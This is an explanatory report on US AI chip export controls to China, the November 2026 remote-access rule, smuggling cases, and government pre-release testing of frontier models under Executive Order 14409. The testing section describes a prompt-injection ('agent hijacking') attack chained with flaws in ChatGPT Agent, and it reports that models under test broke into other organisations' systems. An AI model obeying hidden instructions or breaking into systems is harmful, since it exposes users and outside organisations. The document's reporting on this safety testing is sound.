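The models that Chinese developers can offer depend partly on these decisions. DeepSeek trained V3, the open-weight model it released in December 2024, on the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. It reported that the full training took about 2.8 million chip-hours. The H200 is about as fast at arithmetic, so a company with 10,000 of them could repeat that training in about 12 days if it used them as efficiently. Neither figure includes the experiments that came before, which can also use a great deal of computing power.

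At the same 40% efficiency as in the Diffusion Rule example, a larger, frontier-scale run of 10^26 operations would take about 290 days on 10,000 H200s and about 39 days on the 75,000 that BIS approved for Alibaba. Beijing's import limits therefore mattered in practice. The chips it admitted could train a good model, but training a very large one on a single company's share would have been slow.

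DeepSeek and Alibaba often publish their models' weights, so a chip shortage in China may delay their next models but does not stop people abroad from running those already published on chips elsewhere. The shortage more directly affects Chinese companies' own chatbots and APIs, which need chips to serve every customer.

A condition in the January rule could affect open-weight models. If a buyer rents out its chips, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not transfer weights trained on them to users not named in the licence application, or without authorisation from BIS. Read literally, this would require a cloud company such as Alibaba to get BIS's agreement before publishing a model trained on licensed H200s, even though published weights fall outside the export rules. The rule does not mention publication, and BIS may not have intended to restrict it. BIS would also have trouble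 proving which chips a company had used.

### Whether to sell

Huang argued that the United States should not give up the Chinese market, which he estimated at about $50 billion a year. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding it would be "a disservice to our country". Developers who use Nvidia's chips also write for its software, and moving years of work to another system is expensive. On this view, each sale keeps Chinese engineers improving American tools and takes customers and revenue from Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips. Kessler similarly argued in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

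The events of 2026 count against much of this. Beijing let companies have some H200s for training, where Chinese chips were weakest, and tried to reserve the work of running models for domestic suppliers. This let China use American chips where it most needed them while protecting Huawei's market. Defenders of the sales could fairly answer that Beijing must have taken dependence on American technology seriously to hold back chips its companies badly wanted. But if Beijing can prevent that dependence, the United States doesn't gain much from offering the chips.

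Nvidia also does not seem to need Chinese revenue to fund its research. It reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 2026, and its adjusted operating expenses, which include research, were $8.2 billion. A Chinese market of $50 billion a year would add about 13% to sales at that rate. That matters to shareholders, but Nvidia keeps more than half of its revenue as profit and can already pay for more research if it wants to. The government's share was also small, since a 25% tariff on $2.4 billion of chips would yield about $600 million.

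How much American chip sales hurt Huawei depends on whether Huawei can make enough chips to meet demand. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026. A 910C has a TPP of roughly 12,500. If the chips that BIS approved in six months were H200s, they had nearly twice the computing power of all the 910Cs Huawei planned to make in 2026. The Huawei figures are forecasts, and its actual output in 2026 may have been quite different. But if Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an H200 sold to Alibaba adds to China's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei.

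Opponents of the sales argue that Chinese developers' greatest shortage is computing power, since they have engineers, data and money. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of funds. Rising prices support this argument. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. The requests for 3.4 million chips also point to strong demand, although companies may ask for more than they expect to get.

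Supporters of the sales can reply that Chinese companies will find other computing power anyway, from smuggled chips, data centres abroad or weaker chips that need no licence. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported that the three companies had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules. But Nvidia expected to fill perhaps 5% to 10% of those orders, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* later put the share at 1% of orders that had grown to $70 billion. With substitutes that scarce, the H200s would have made a large difference to China's supply.

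Many members of Congress opposed the sales from the start. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for Mast's AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block exports of AI chips to adversaries and ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for two years (Axios, *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*, 2026). David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post that said the bill would make it harder for the president to position the country against China (ArcaMax). In December 2025, days after Trump announced the sales, Sacks had said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, 2026).

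## The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

The H200 licences were for Chinese companies that wanted to own American chips. Until November 2026, the same companies could use faster chips without a licence, as long as the chips stayed outside China and belonged to someone else. For example, a data centre company in Malaysia could buy Nvidia's B200s and rent them over the internet to a developer in Beijing, who could train a model on them and download the weights.

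BIS had left this route open. In January 2009 it said in an opinion that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer sends in programs and data and gets results back, while the chip stays where it is. BIS could object if a supplier knew that the computing would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but it had no similar power over ordinary commercial AI.

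The Wall Street Journal described one such arrangement in November 2025. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a data centre in Jakarta, and the Shanghai company INF Tech was to use them. The chips had a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 83 million, or roughly 36,000 each. INF Tech would have had almost no chance of getting a licence to import even one of them.

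### What needs a licence

The interim final rule of November 19, 2026 added a new section, § 744.24, to the EAR. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced AI chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a Group D:5 country. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, such as a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is, and whether the customer rents from it directly or through a reseller.

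The Bureau of Industry and Security cited military and intelligence uses as its reason for the rule, including cyber-espionage, disinformation and improving weapons. It wanted to restrict running advanced models as well as training them.

BIS will review applications case by case, which is oddly lenient compared with its other rules. A Chinese company that wants to place its own H200s in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial, but a Malaysian company faces no such presumption if it wants to rent H200s to that Chinese company.

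#### How much computing is "significant"

The threshold is a total of 12,000,000 TPP, which is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier for the Diffusion Rule, a frontier-scale training run on 760 H100s would take:

10^26 ÷ (760 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 330 million seconds, or more than 10 years

A Chinese developer can still rent enough computing power to train a smaller model, such as one like DeepSeek's V3, without anyone needing a licence under the new section. V3 needed 2.8 million chip-hours, which would take about five months on 760 chips of similar speed.

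TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't seem to depend on how long a rental lasts. Renting 1,000 H100s for a week exceeds it, but renting 700 for three years does not, even though the longer rental provides about 110 times as much computing.

BIS adds together "linked data centers", so an operator can't avoid the threshold just by spreading one customer's chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A developer that trained one model across ten sites would probably link them in this sense. But a company that only wants to run a finished model can put a separate copy at each site, and the copies don't need to communicate much. Splitting up a rental may therefore be a more effective way to avoid the threshold when running models than when training them.

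#### Recommender systems and ownership

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS judged that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is important to companies like ByteDance and Alibaba, which run very large recommender systems and also develop frontier models. It is hard to enforce because the same chip can run a recommender system at one time and train a language model at another. The owner of a data centre knows which customer is using a chip but may not know the purpose.

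Data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters must check their customers for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Group D:5 or Macau. These checks go further than the licence requirement, which depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A start-up in Singapore with a Chinese minority shareholder might pass the headquarters test, but its supplier would still have to identify the shareholder and consider whether someone in China actually controlled the company.

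The rule also limits a common exclusion from the EAR. Under the *de minimis* provisions, a foreign-made product with only a small share of controlled American parts normally falls outside the regulations. Morrison Foerster notes that companies can't rely on these provisions if they know that a chip is going to a prohibited use, even when the chip is inside a foreign-made server.

### Why the rule controls the chip and not the rental

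ECRA gives BIS power over the export, re-export and in-country transfer of items, meaning goods, software and technology. Computing time is not clearly any of these, and BIS had twice said that the EAR did not cover supplying it. Wiley notes that the new rule narrows that position but does not entirely overturn it. The rule makes the supply of chips depend on what their owner will do with them, much as BIS already did for chips that might go to a weapons programme.

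Under the rule, an owner or operator that starts to supply significant computing to Chinese companies after the original export needs a licence, even if it had no part in that export. The EAR define an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country, so an owner can "transfer" a chip without moving it. If the control ended at delivery, an owner could easily evade it by buying chips for European customers and renting them to a Chinese one a month later.

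Rentals that began before November 19 are a harder case, because an owner that continues an old contract doesn't change the chip's use. Under the rule, data centres with such rentals must obtain a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS may have chosen to threaten to withhold future chip shipments because its power over the old rentals was doubtful. Morrison Foerster calls several of the rule's statements about the legal status of past rentals "contestable".

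The new control does not seem to cover chips in the United States, because a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia uses chips that nobody has exported, and an in-country transfer can take place only in a foreign country. Congress has considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access itself.

### Five countries and the American exclusion

The rule also requires a licence for advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

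This requirement does not apply to companies headquartered in the United States or to foreign subsidiaries of American parents. The seller must report the transaction to BIS but does not have to wait for permission. The Diffusion Rule would also have favoured American cloud companies over local ones in these countries. The new rule sets no national caps, but a Malaysian company that serves only Malaysian hospitals must now apply for a licence that an American competitor does not need.

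Under the rule, the Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion. They could face consequences such as import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower standing in the American export control system. Malaysia had already begun requiring permits to export or tranship American AI chips in July 2025, but those permits apply to chips that leave the country, so they did not restrict rentals.

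The rule also covers foundries, which manufacture chips that other companies have designed, and the companies that package those chips. Under a rule from January 2025, they must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data centre chip unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer, or they can show otherwise in one of several permitted ways. The new rule removes some of those ways, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. BIS wants to stop companies in restricted countries from having their own AI chips made in a third country. If they could do that, limits on buying or renting Nvidia chips would be much less effective.

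### Two data centres in Malaysia

Suppose that an American cloud company and a Malaysian company each own a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia. Each wants to buy 8,000 H200s and rent 2,000 of them to a developer headquartered in Beijing. The Beijing developer's share at each site is:

2,000 × 15,800 = 31,600,000 TPP

Before November 2026, neither purchase needed a licence in practice, because BIS was not enforcing the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement. Both companies could then rent the chips to the developer for ordinary commercial AI.

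| Situation after the rule | American-owned | Malaysian-owned |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 chips rented to the Beijing developer | Licence needed because of the customer | Licence needed because of the customer and the country |
| 700 chips rented to the Beijing developer | No licence, but the seller reports the sale | Licence needed because of the country |
| No Chinese customers | No licence, but the seller reports the sale | Licence needed because of the country |

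The American company can keep a small Chinese customer, since 700 H200s come to about 11 million TPP. It would need a licence to later rent that customer another 1,300 chips it already owns. The Malaysian company has to apply whatever it does, and dropping its Chinese customer would probably improve its chances. The Beijing developer loses most of its capacity at both sites unless BIS approves the rentals.

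### The Nvidia affair

Wiley called the rule "long-awaited", and BIS almost certainly took more than a week to write its 132 pages. But BIS released it just after a scandal at Nvidia, and *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described it as the first policy response to that scandal.

In early November 2026, newspapers reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), a former executive of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. Megaspeed was an official Nvidia partner with priority access to its chips, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Alice Huang reportedly helped broker $12 billion in deals between the two companies, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Jensen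 Huang resigned on November 12, and BIS announced the rule three days later.

Huang has admitted the affair. He also told senators that he continued it after Nvidia put Megaspeed on a do-not-ship list and after he learned that Singapore authorities had detained Alice Huang, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026).

US authorities have concluded that she worked for Chinese intelligence, according to media reports, but this is still an allegation, and Beijing denies it. Singapore's home affairs ministry said police had found insufficient evidence of offences relating to Megaspeed, but it barred her from returning because she had given the police inaccurate information. Huang told President Trump he had no idea she was a spy.

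After a brief absence, Huang was Nvidia's chief executive again by December 3, when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Trump had called him twice while he was away, and Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. Huang told the committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

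The scandal is an awkward justification for the main part of the rule. Megaspeed is suspected of helping to move chips into China, which was already illegal, whereas § 744.24 restricts rentals that BIS had allowed for years. The licence requirement for Singapore and the other four countries addresses smuggling more directly.

### Smuggling cases and their size

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors in New York linked Megaspeed to smuggling in court, apparently for the first time. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao. He allegedly paid for servers containing Nvidia chips, used his own companies to hide that the servers were for Megaspeed and customers in China, and arranged to ship them there. Prosecutors say some of the customers had ties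 to the Chinese military.

The indictment extends a case from March 2026 against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, and others. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described the servers as assembled in the United States. Liaw is awaiting trial. Shao and a third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, are fugitives. The charges do not accuse Nvidia or Jensen Huang of taking part.

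Viviani (2026), in *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case*, valued the case at $2.5 billion, while Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reported more than 1,000 servers. If both figures described the same thousand or so servers, each server would have cost about $2.5 million, many times the price of a server with eight H200s on China's unofficial market in late 2025. Either there were far more than 1,000 servers, or the $2.5 billion includes sales that prosecutors do not say ended in China.

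Other cases are smaller. A Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. In November 2025, federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people over shipments that included 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over about $390 million worth of servers that had gone on to Malaysia.

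Court cases cover only detected smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence is poor. The median is far below the 879,000 chips that BIS approved for sale to China in the six months to May 2026, although few of those seem to have arrived.

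### Whether BIS can enforce it

The New York case gives reason to doubt that inspections are reliable. The defendants allegedly set up "dummy" servers for US inspectors to see after the real ones had gone to China, according to an AFP report in The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). An inspector who only counts servers can miss this. Rentals are even harder to check, because the chips can be where they should be while a reseller passes access to a customer the owner doesn't know about.

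BIS has few people for such work. In 2023 one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and the bureau's budget in fiscal 2025 was about $191 million. The new rule gives the bureau more licence applications to review, more sales reports to read and another kind of violation to investigate.

Much therefore depends on companies' own checks. BIS had tried this on a smaller scale in January 2026, when it required buyers of licensed H200s in China to screen out unauthorised remote users, according to the Federal Register. The November rule binds a supplier only if the supplier has "knowledge" of a prohibited rental. Huang told senators that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happened at its "customer's customer's customer". If so, Nvidia will seldom know enough to need a licence under the new section, and the burden will fall mainly on data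 centre owners.

The owners have a strong reason to comply, because a company that wants to stay in business needs each new generation of chips and BIS can cut off its supply. Large cloud companies will probably turn away Chinese customers above the threshold. The rule is likely to work less well against companies set up to serve such customers, which can close and reopen under another name.

Congress is also looking at how the Commerce Department handled earlier warnings. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the letters that would show what the department told Nvidia. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said at the December 3 hearing that one of the main questions was "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The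 committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

Companies can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster advised its clients to consider commenting on the 12,000,000 TPP threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centres. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to review its compliance with export controls, according to its Singaporean director.

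## Government testing before release and Executive Order 14409

Chip controls give the US government little say over when an American developer releases a model or who uses it first, so the government has mostly relied on developers to let its experts test new models voluntarily. This cooperation began in 2024 with two companies and a scientific institute. By August 2026 it also involved the National Security Agency (NSA), a classified test of hacking ability, and rules that the White House had shown to companies but not the public.

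### The testing agreements

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to give it access to major new models before and after public release. In return, the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024), so either company could stop sharing its models.

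Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its work was expected to shift from safety towards faster AI development, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, but it continued to test models. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The total seems to include models already on the market, so the number of pre-release evaluations is probably lower.

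Developers often provide CAISI with versions of their models that have reduced or removed safeguards. They train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also use classifiers, separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. A tester who gets only refusals can't tell how much the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards. CyberScoop reported that American and British government researchers have also had access to the companies' classifiers and training data.

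The tests concentrate on national security, including hacking and chemical and biological weapons. CAISI can draw on the TRAINS Taskforce for expertise it lacks. The taskforce began in November 2024 with members from the NSA, the Department of Energy's national laboratories and several other agencies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* also lists nuclear security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities among the taskforce's subjects. Officials from across the government can take part in CAISI's evaluations, and the agreements allow for testing in classified environments.

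Developers receive reports of what the testers found. In the best-documented case, from July 2025, CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and other software on a person's behalf. The testers first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. The combined attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent had access to and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

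This is good evidence that government testers can find flaws a developer has missed, but weaker evidence for testing before release. CAISI used its early access to learn how the product worked, but it attacked the version OpenAI had already released, so customers were apparently exposed while CAISI was testing. CAISI did similar security work with Anthropic, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). Under voluntary agreements like these, CAISI can report a problem but can't stop a company from releasing the model.

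### Claude Mythos Preview and the change in policy

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications without human help. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave about 50 organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar.

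Defenders mainly need to find flaws, while attackers also have to exploit them. A model that could exploit flaws by itself would therefore have been especially useful to attackers, which somewhat supports Anthropic's decision to hold it back.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic, a private company, was deciding which organisations could protect themselves first. The White House soon wanted a part in that decision, and by early May it had come out against Anthropic's plan to add another 70 organisations. It cited national security and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both them and the government. The second reason suggests that officials were also concerned about the government's own access as a customer.

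The administration had dismissed many proposals for AI safety rules. In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director held two meetings about the new models, one with technology and cybersecurity companies and the other with trade groups. The office also discussed having the Pentagon test the safety of models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). CAISI announced its three new agreements the day after reports of these plans. Chris Fall had just replaced Collin Burns as its director. Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was reportedly pushed out after four days.

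A draft executive order from May would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some industry officials wanted 14 days. The order President Trump signed on June 2 set the limit at 30 days. It also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). In the Diffusion Rule, BIS had treated 12 months as about one generation of models, so the draft's limit was about a quarter of a generation and the signed order's is about a twelfth.

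### What section 3 of the order provides

Executive Order 14409 deals mostly with cyber defence, and only its third section concerns the release of models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three lead agencies 60 days to prepare a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The agencies were the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks.

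The benchmark scores models on a set of tasks that measure "advanced cyber capabilities", and a model that scores above a certain threshold becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. Read strictly, the sentence lets the director choose the threshold, but it probably also covers designating each model. Officials can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

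The order does not name CAISI, although CAISI is the developers' usual contact in the government. The Commerce Secretary has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. The benchmark is narrower than CAISI's own testing. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not become a covered frontier model.

The Diffusion Rule's threshold depended on the number of operations in a training run, which a developer could count for itself. A model's abilities are a better guide to its danger than the amount of computation used to train it, but a developer can't work out a model's score on a secret test, so it has to ask the government for the result.

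Under the framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will have early access.

The order does not define "trusted partner". It says early access should promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. An earlier section directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The government and the developer choose the partners together, but the order has no procedure for settling the matter if they disagree.

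#### When the 30 days end

Under the order, the 30 days come before the date on which developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government itself counts as a trusted partner, and the public gets access later. News reports often mistakenly describe the 30 days as preceding public release, as *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) does.

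| Stage | Who has access | Length under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access | The developer and the government | Up to 30 days |
| Early access | Trusted partners as well | Not specified |
| Wider release | Other customers | Not specified |

Suppose a developer gives the government access on March 1 and trusted partners get the model on March 31. If the partners then need six weeks to repair their software, the developer can release the model more widely on May 12, 72 days after the government first received it. The public could also get it sooner, since the government may finish before the 30-day maximum. If the developer has no separate stage for trusted partners, the usual description is accurate in practice.

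#### The clause on licensing

Section 3 ends with a clause, intended to reassure the industry, that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. A developer can therefore release a covered frontier model without taking part, and the order contains no penalty for doing so.

The clause limits only what agencies can do under section 3. Section 5 expressly preserves the powers Congress has given them in other laws. BIS could still act under the Export Control Reform Act, and the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models later in June. The order made early access voluntary, but it didn't protect developers from other kinds of government action, whether or not they gave that access.

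### The framework of August 2026

The 60 days ended on August 1. Two days later a White House official said the framework was complete but declined to describe its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and the official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies. On August 4 White House staff went through the framework with industry. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft attended. Forlini's sources said a variety of smaller companies came too, but a source told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that only a handful of companies were in the room when the framework was discussed. Both accounts could be right if officials held more than one meeting that day.

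Three people told Axios that the White House had no plan to publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Asked about this, the official said that things being unclassified did not mean the administration was "going to broadcast them to everyone." That hardly explains why the framework should be withheld. A better reason would be that the rules reveal how the government protects models or what it looks for in them, but the White House did not argue this publicly.

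#### What is known of its terms

Nolan gave the fullest account, drawing on press reports and a person familiar with the briefing. The framework reportedly applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, but officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The order's only test is of hacking ability, so the framework's terms could cover other dangers that the classified benchmark doesn't measure. It is unclear how the framework's definition fits with the order's.

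Officials asked companies to submit models as close to ready for launch as possible. Tests of an early version can mislead, because developers often improve a model greatly in the last months of training. But a company that submits a finished model has less time to fix problems the testers find and can't easily use the 30 days for its own work on the model.

During the review, the model is to stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Employees' access would also be limited, and Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If he is right, this may be the framework's most demanding term, because AI companies use their unreleased models to write code and do research, and a month without the newest model could slow work on the next one.

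The NSA's role is also less clear than it appears in the order. Its director decides which models count as covered, but officials from several parts of the administration will reportedly carry out the review. The government has not announced who would settle a disagreement among them.

#### Smaller and open-weight developers

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which is hard to justify on security grounds. A developer can change a closed model or shut off access to it after release, but can't recall published weights, so early government access is more valuable for open-weight models. The voluntary framework also does little about the models that worry US officials most, since Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have no obvious reason to submit theirs.

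Leaving out open-weight models could help their American developers by sparing them a possible delay, but several of these developers worried that customers would come to treat a completed review as government approval and prefer closed models that had it. Some didn't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily, which a large company that attended the briefing could at least ask. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the text published.

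Other critics had little in common except their objection to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, saw a "de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what it contains. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, said oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". An article on the AI Now Institute's website said that, judging by what had leaked, the framework seemed to miss many of the main concerns about AI safety.

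The White House had still not published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News. Officials had also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the June order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### The accord of September 29, 2026

The next White House agreement was public but much less specific. On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It followed several incidents in which models being tested had broken into other organisations' systems. The accord covers how companies control their own models.

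*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up. The first is to monitor a model's abilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use, and to keep it from accessing technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently. Finally, a committee of independent board members receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

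The accord's reported terms do not give the government access to models, set a waiting period, or give officials a role in choosing customers. A company could keep every promise in the accord without showing CAISI or the NSA anything, because the outside auditor does not have to be a public body.

The accord also has no announced means of enforcement, though it allows that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the accord as only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board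 to police the safety of AI tools but named no members, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

The three arrangements do not cover the same companies.

| Company | CAISI agreement announced by May 2026 | Reported at the August 4 briefing | Signed the September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
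| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Not reported | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Yes |

### Whether early access is worth its costs

Early access protects people only if somebody uses the time to repair software. Someone has to find a flaw, write a fix and distribute it, and then users have to install it. In the first stage under the order, only the developer and the government have the model, so a bank gains nothing from those 30 days unless officials find flaws in software it uses and report them. The order directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for this purpose, and the White House has launched a programme called Gold Eagle to coordinate cyber defence with AI, according to The Next Web. Most private repair work would still have to wait for the second stage, whose length the order does not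 set. The argument over 90, 30 or 14 days therefore concerned the government's time with a model and settled little about how much time defenders would have.

The number of partners matters at least as much. If Anthropic had added 70 organisations to the first 50, more than twice as many defenders could have used Mythos Preview. Each new partner also adds a place where an intruder might gain access to the model, which is a fair reason for caution. But a short list leaves many organisations unprepared when the developer, or a rival with a similar model, makes the same abilities widely available.

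The case for involving the NSA is that its staff have studied flaws and hacking techniques that outside researchers have never seen, and can judge whether a model has reached the level of a skilled government team. They can't put that knowledge into a public test without revealing it. But the agency has a conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign systems as well as defending American ones. A month of exclusive access to the best hacking model could help with both. The order requires the framework to include rules on how the government may use a model. Since the White House has not published the framework, outsiders can't check whether those rules stop the NSA from using a submitted model in its own operations.

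Keeping tests secret also makes it harder to keep the model secure. If the developer runs the model on its own servers and testers send in their questions, the company may learn what the questions are. If the government runs the model in a classified facility, there is a second copy of the weights that someone could steal. Detailed logs and limits on access reduce that risk but don't remove it.

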